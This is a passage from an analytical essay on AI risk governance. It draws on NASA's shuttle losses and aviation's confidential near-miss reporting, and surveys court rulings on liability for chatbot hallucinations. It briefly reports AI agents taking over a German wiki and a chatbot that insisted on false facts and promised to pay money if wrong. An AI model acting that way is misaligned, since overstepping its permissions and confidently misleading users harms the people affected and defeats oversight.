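| They go on counting the failure | NASA had recorded only half of the ramp's known foam losses as anomalies | OpenAI looks for attacks, but gave no success rate |
| Someone independent can reopen the decision | Thiokol's engineers could object to the launch but not stop it | OpenAI judged its own defences |
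| Those who accept the risk bear its cost | Challenger's crew took no part in the teleconference | Users bear much of it |

NASA's own definition of an accepted risk required understanding the cause, but a long, carefully measured record can substitute for that understanding if the conditions of use stay the same. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A past record isn't enough for prompt injection, because attackers change the conditions on purpose, or for a new model whose behaviour may differ from the last one's.

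A stated limit is useful only if someone can tell when the system has crossed it. For an agent, the clearest limits are permissions. A tester can check "this agent may read mail but not send it" in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a general claim like "this agent is robust".

Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company's safety staff be able to delay a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. They also recommend that anyone who objects on safety grounds get a written answer, and that each stage of a staged release require evidence of safety, rather than going ahead unless someone finds evidence of danger. They want outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for access or money, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in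 full. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't meet that standard of independence, since METR needs the company's cooperation and Anthropic could have vetoed the October review.

### Does no-fault reporting work?

Counting failures depends on people reporting them, and people are less likely to report a failure if doing so can get them into trouble. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to pass such warnings to other airlines.

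Under ASRS, pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. The paper calls such a system "anonymous", but ASRS is better described as confidential, because its analysts can call people with questions about their reports before deleting their names.

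The roughly two million reports filed with ASRS are good evidence that people use it, although protection from penalties gives them a reason to file even when there is little to learn. Evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker, and Barkett and colleagues offer none. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning instruments have also improved, so we can't isolate the effect of ASRS. Its reports also can't show whether a given hazard is growing, because they are voluntary and, as ASRS itself warns, their number doesn't indicate how common a problem is.

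After Challenger, NASA set up a similar confidential reporting channel for people working on its space programmes. It did not prevent the loss of Columbia, because many people at NASA already knew about the foam. A reporting channel helps when the people in charge don't know about a problem, but much less when they know and have decided it is acceptable.

A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, but a parent whose chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine may never find out. An AI version of ASRS would therefore suit employees and outside testers better than ordinary users. It would have helped little with the June 2026 incidents that OpenAI itself didn't notice until August or September. It could have helped with the agents' takeover of the German wiki, which OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about for weeks, but only if the body receiving the reports could publish them without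 the company's permission.

Protecting the person who reports a failure doesn't require protecting the company from the failure's consequences. A pilot's report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System does not stop passengers from suing the airline after a crash.

### Who pays for a false statement?

The courts will largely decide whether AI companies are liable for false output, and so far they have disagreed about how much a warning excuses. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, an American radio host. The journalist Frederick Riehl had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it eventually invented an allegation that Walters was involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

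Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out three independent grounds on which Walters lost. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the statement as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. He also admitted he had suffered no damage.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors." It is sensible that a company can be at fault for doing too little about errors, but not merely for expecting some. Deciding how much is enough is harder. OpenAI's expert described its efforts as "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute this. But Goldman, a law professor,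 points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry's standard. If every developer tolerated more errors, the legal standard of care could fall.

Goldman also thinks the claim was too weak to be much of a guide to future cases. The court relied heavily on what Riehl knew. The question would have been much harder if a reader had believed the accusation and fired Walters because of it.

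A Chinese court has also considered how careful the provider was. A student asked a chatbot about a university and got false information about its campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and the student later sued. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court published the case on 29 December 2025 as an example of why generative AI is not a "product" subject to strict liability, under which a maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reports that the court also found that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, that the company had warned users and taken measures against hallucination, and that the student had shown no actual harm.

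Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, sums up the Chinese approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy." She advises AI providers to keep incident logs and records of their warnings, which they may need in court. This is the opposite of General Motors' advice to its staff. Where liability depends on fault, a company can use records of failures it found and fixed as part of its defence.

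Warnings do not protect Chinese providers from every claim. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that a court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been convicted of a crime. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that an appeal court ruled against a provider, possibly in the same case, but did not impose strict liability.

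A German court has gone furthest in rejecting the idea that checking AI answers is the user's job. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. The first source Google cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the overviews were Google's own statements, not search results. It ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

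Google argued at the hearing that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI, as Sundar Pichai had told the BBC five months earlier. The court replied that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German law already applies this rule to newspaper front pages, since some people read no further. The overviews were complete answers and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Outside Germany too, a company that sells an AI product as a way to avoid looking things up can't consistently excuse its errors by saying that users should have checked.

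The claim was also for an order to stop a false statement, which German law allows without proof of fault, so it was no defence that such errors are hard to avoid. Google pointed out that the texts had since changed, but the court thought its algorithms might produce them again. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives another reason for the decision. The websites that Google cited had never made the invented statements, so if Google wasn't answerable for them, the publishers might have had nobody to sue.

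The decision is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. The decision awarded no compensation, and the publishers still had to pay a fifth of the court fees.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a case brought by a perfume company, which complained that the summaries used its trademarks while pointing people to cheaper imitations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court found that users understand the summaries as information from other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings need not conflict, because the Berlin summaries matched the search results and linked each statement to its source, while the Munich summaries contained claims that no source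 had made. If this reading is right, a company is most at risk of liability for AI summaries when they contain hallucinations.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that agree with Munich's, and sees the German courts converging. The Berlin decision, which Vetrugno leaves out, makes that less certain. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle part of the question, because the appeal court in Hamm allowed a further appeal. The Hamm case concerned a chatbot that gave false information on a beauty clinic's website. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, much as the Canadian tribunal had done with Air Canada. The cost therefore fell on the business that used the chatbot, which may have had no part in building the model. The developer would be affected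 only if customers like the clinic demanded that it improve its models or cover part of their losses.
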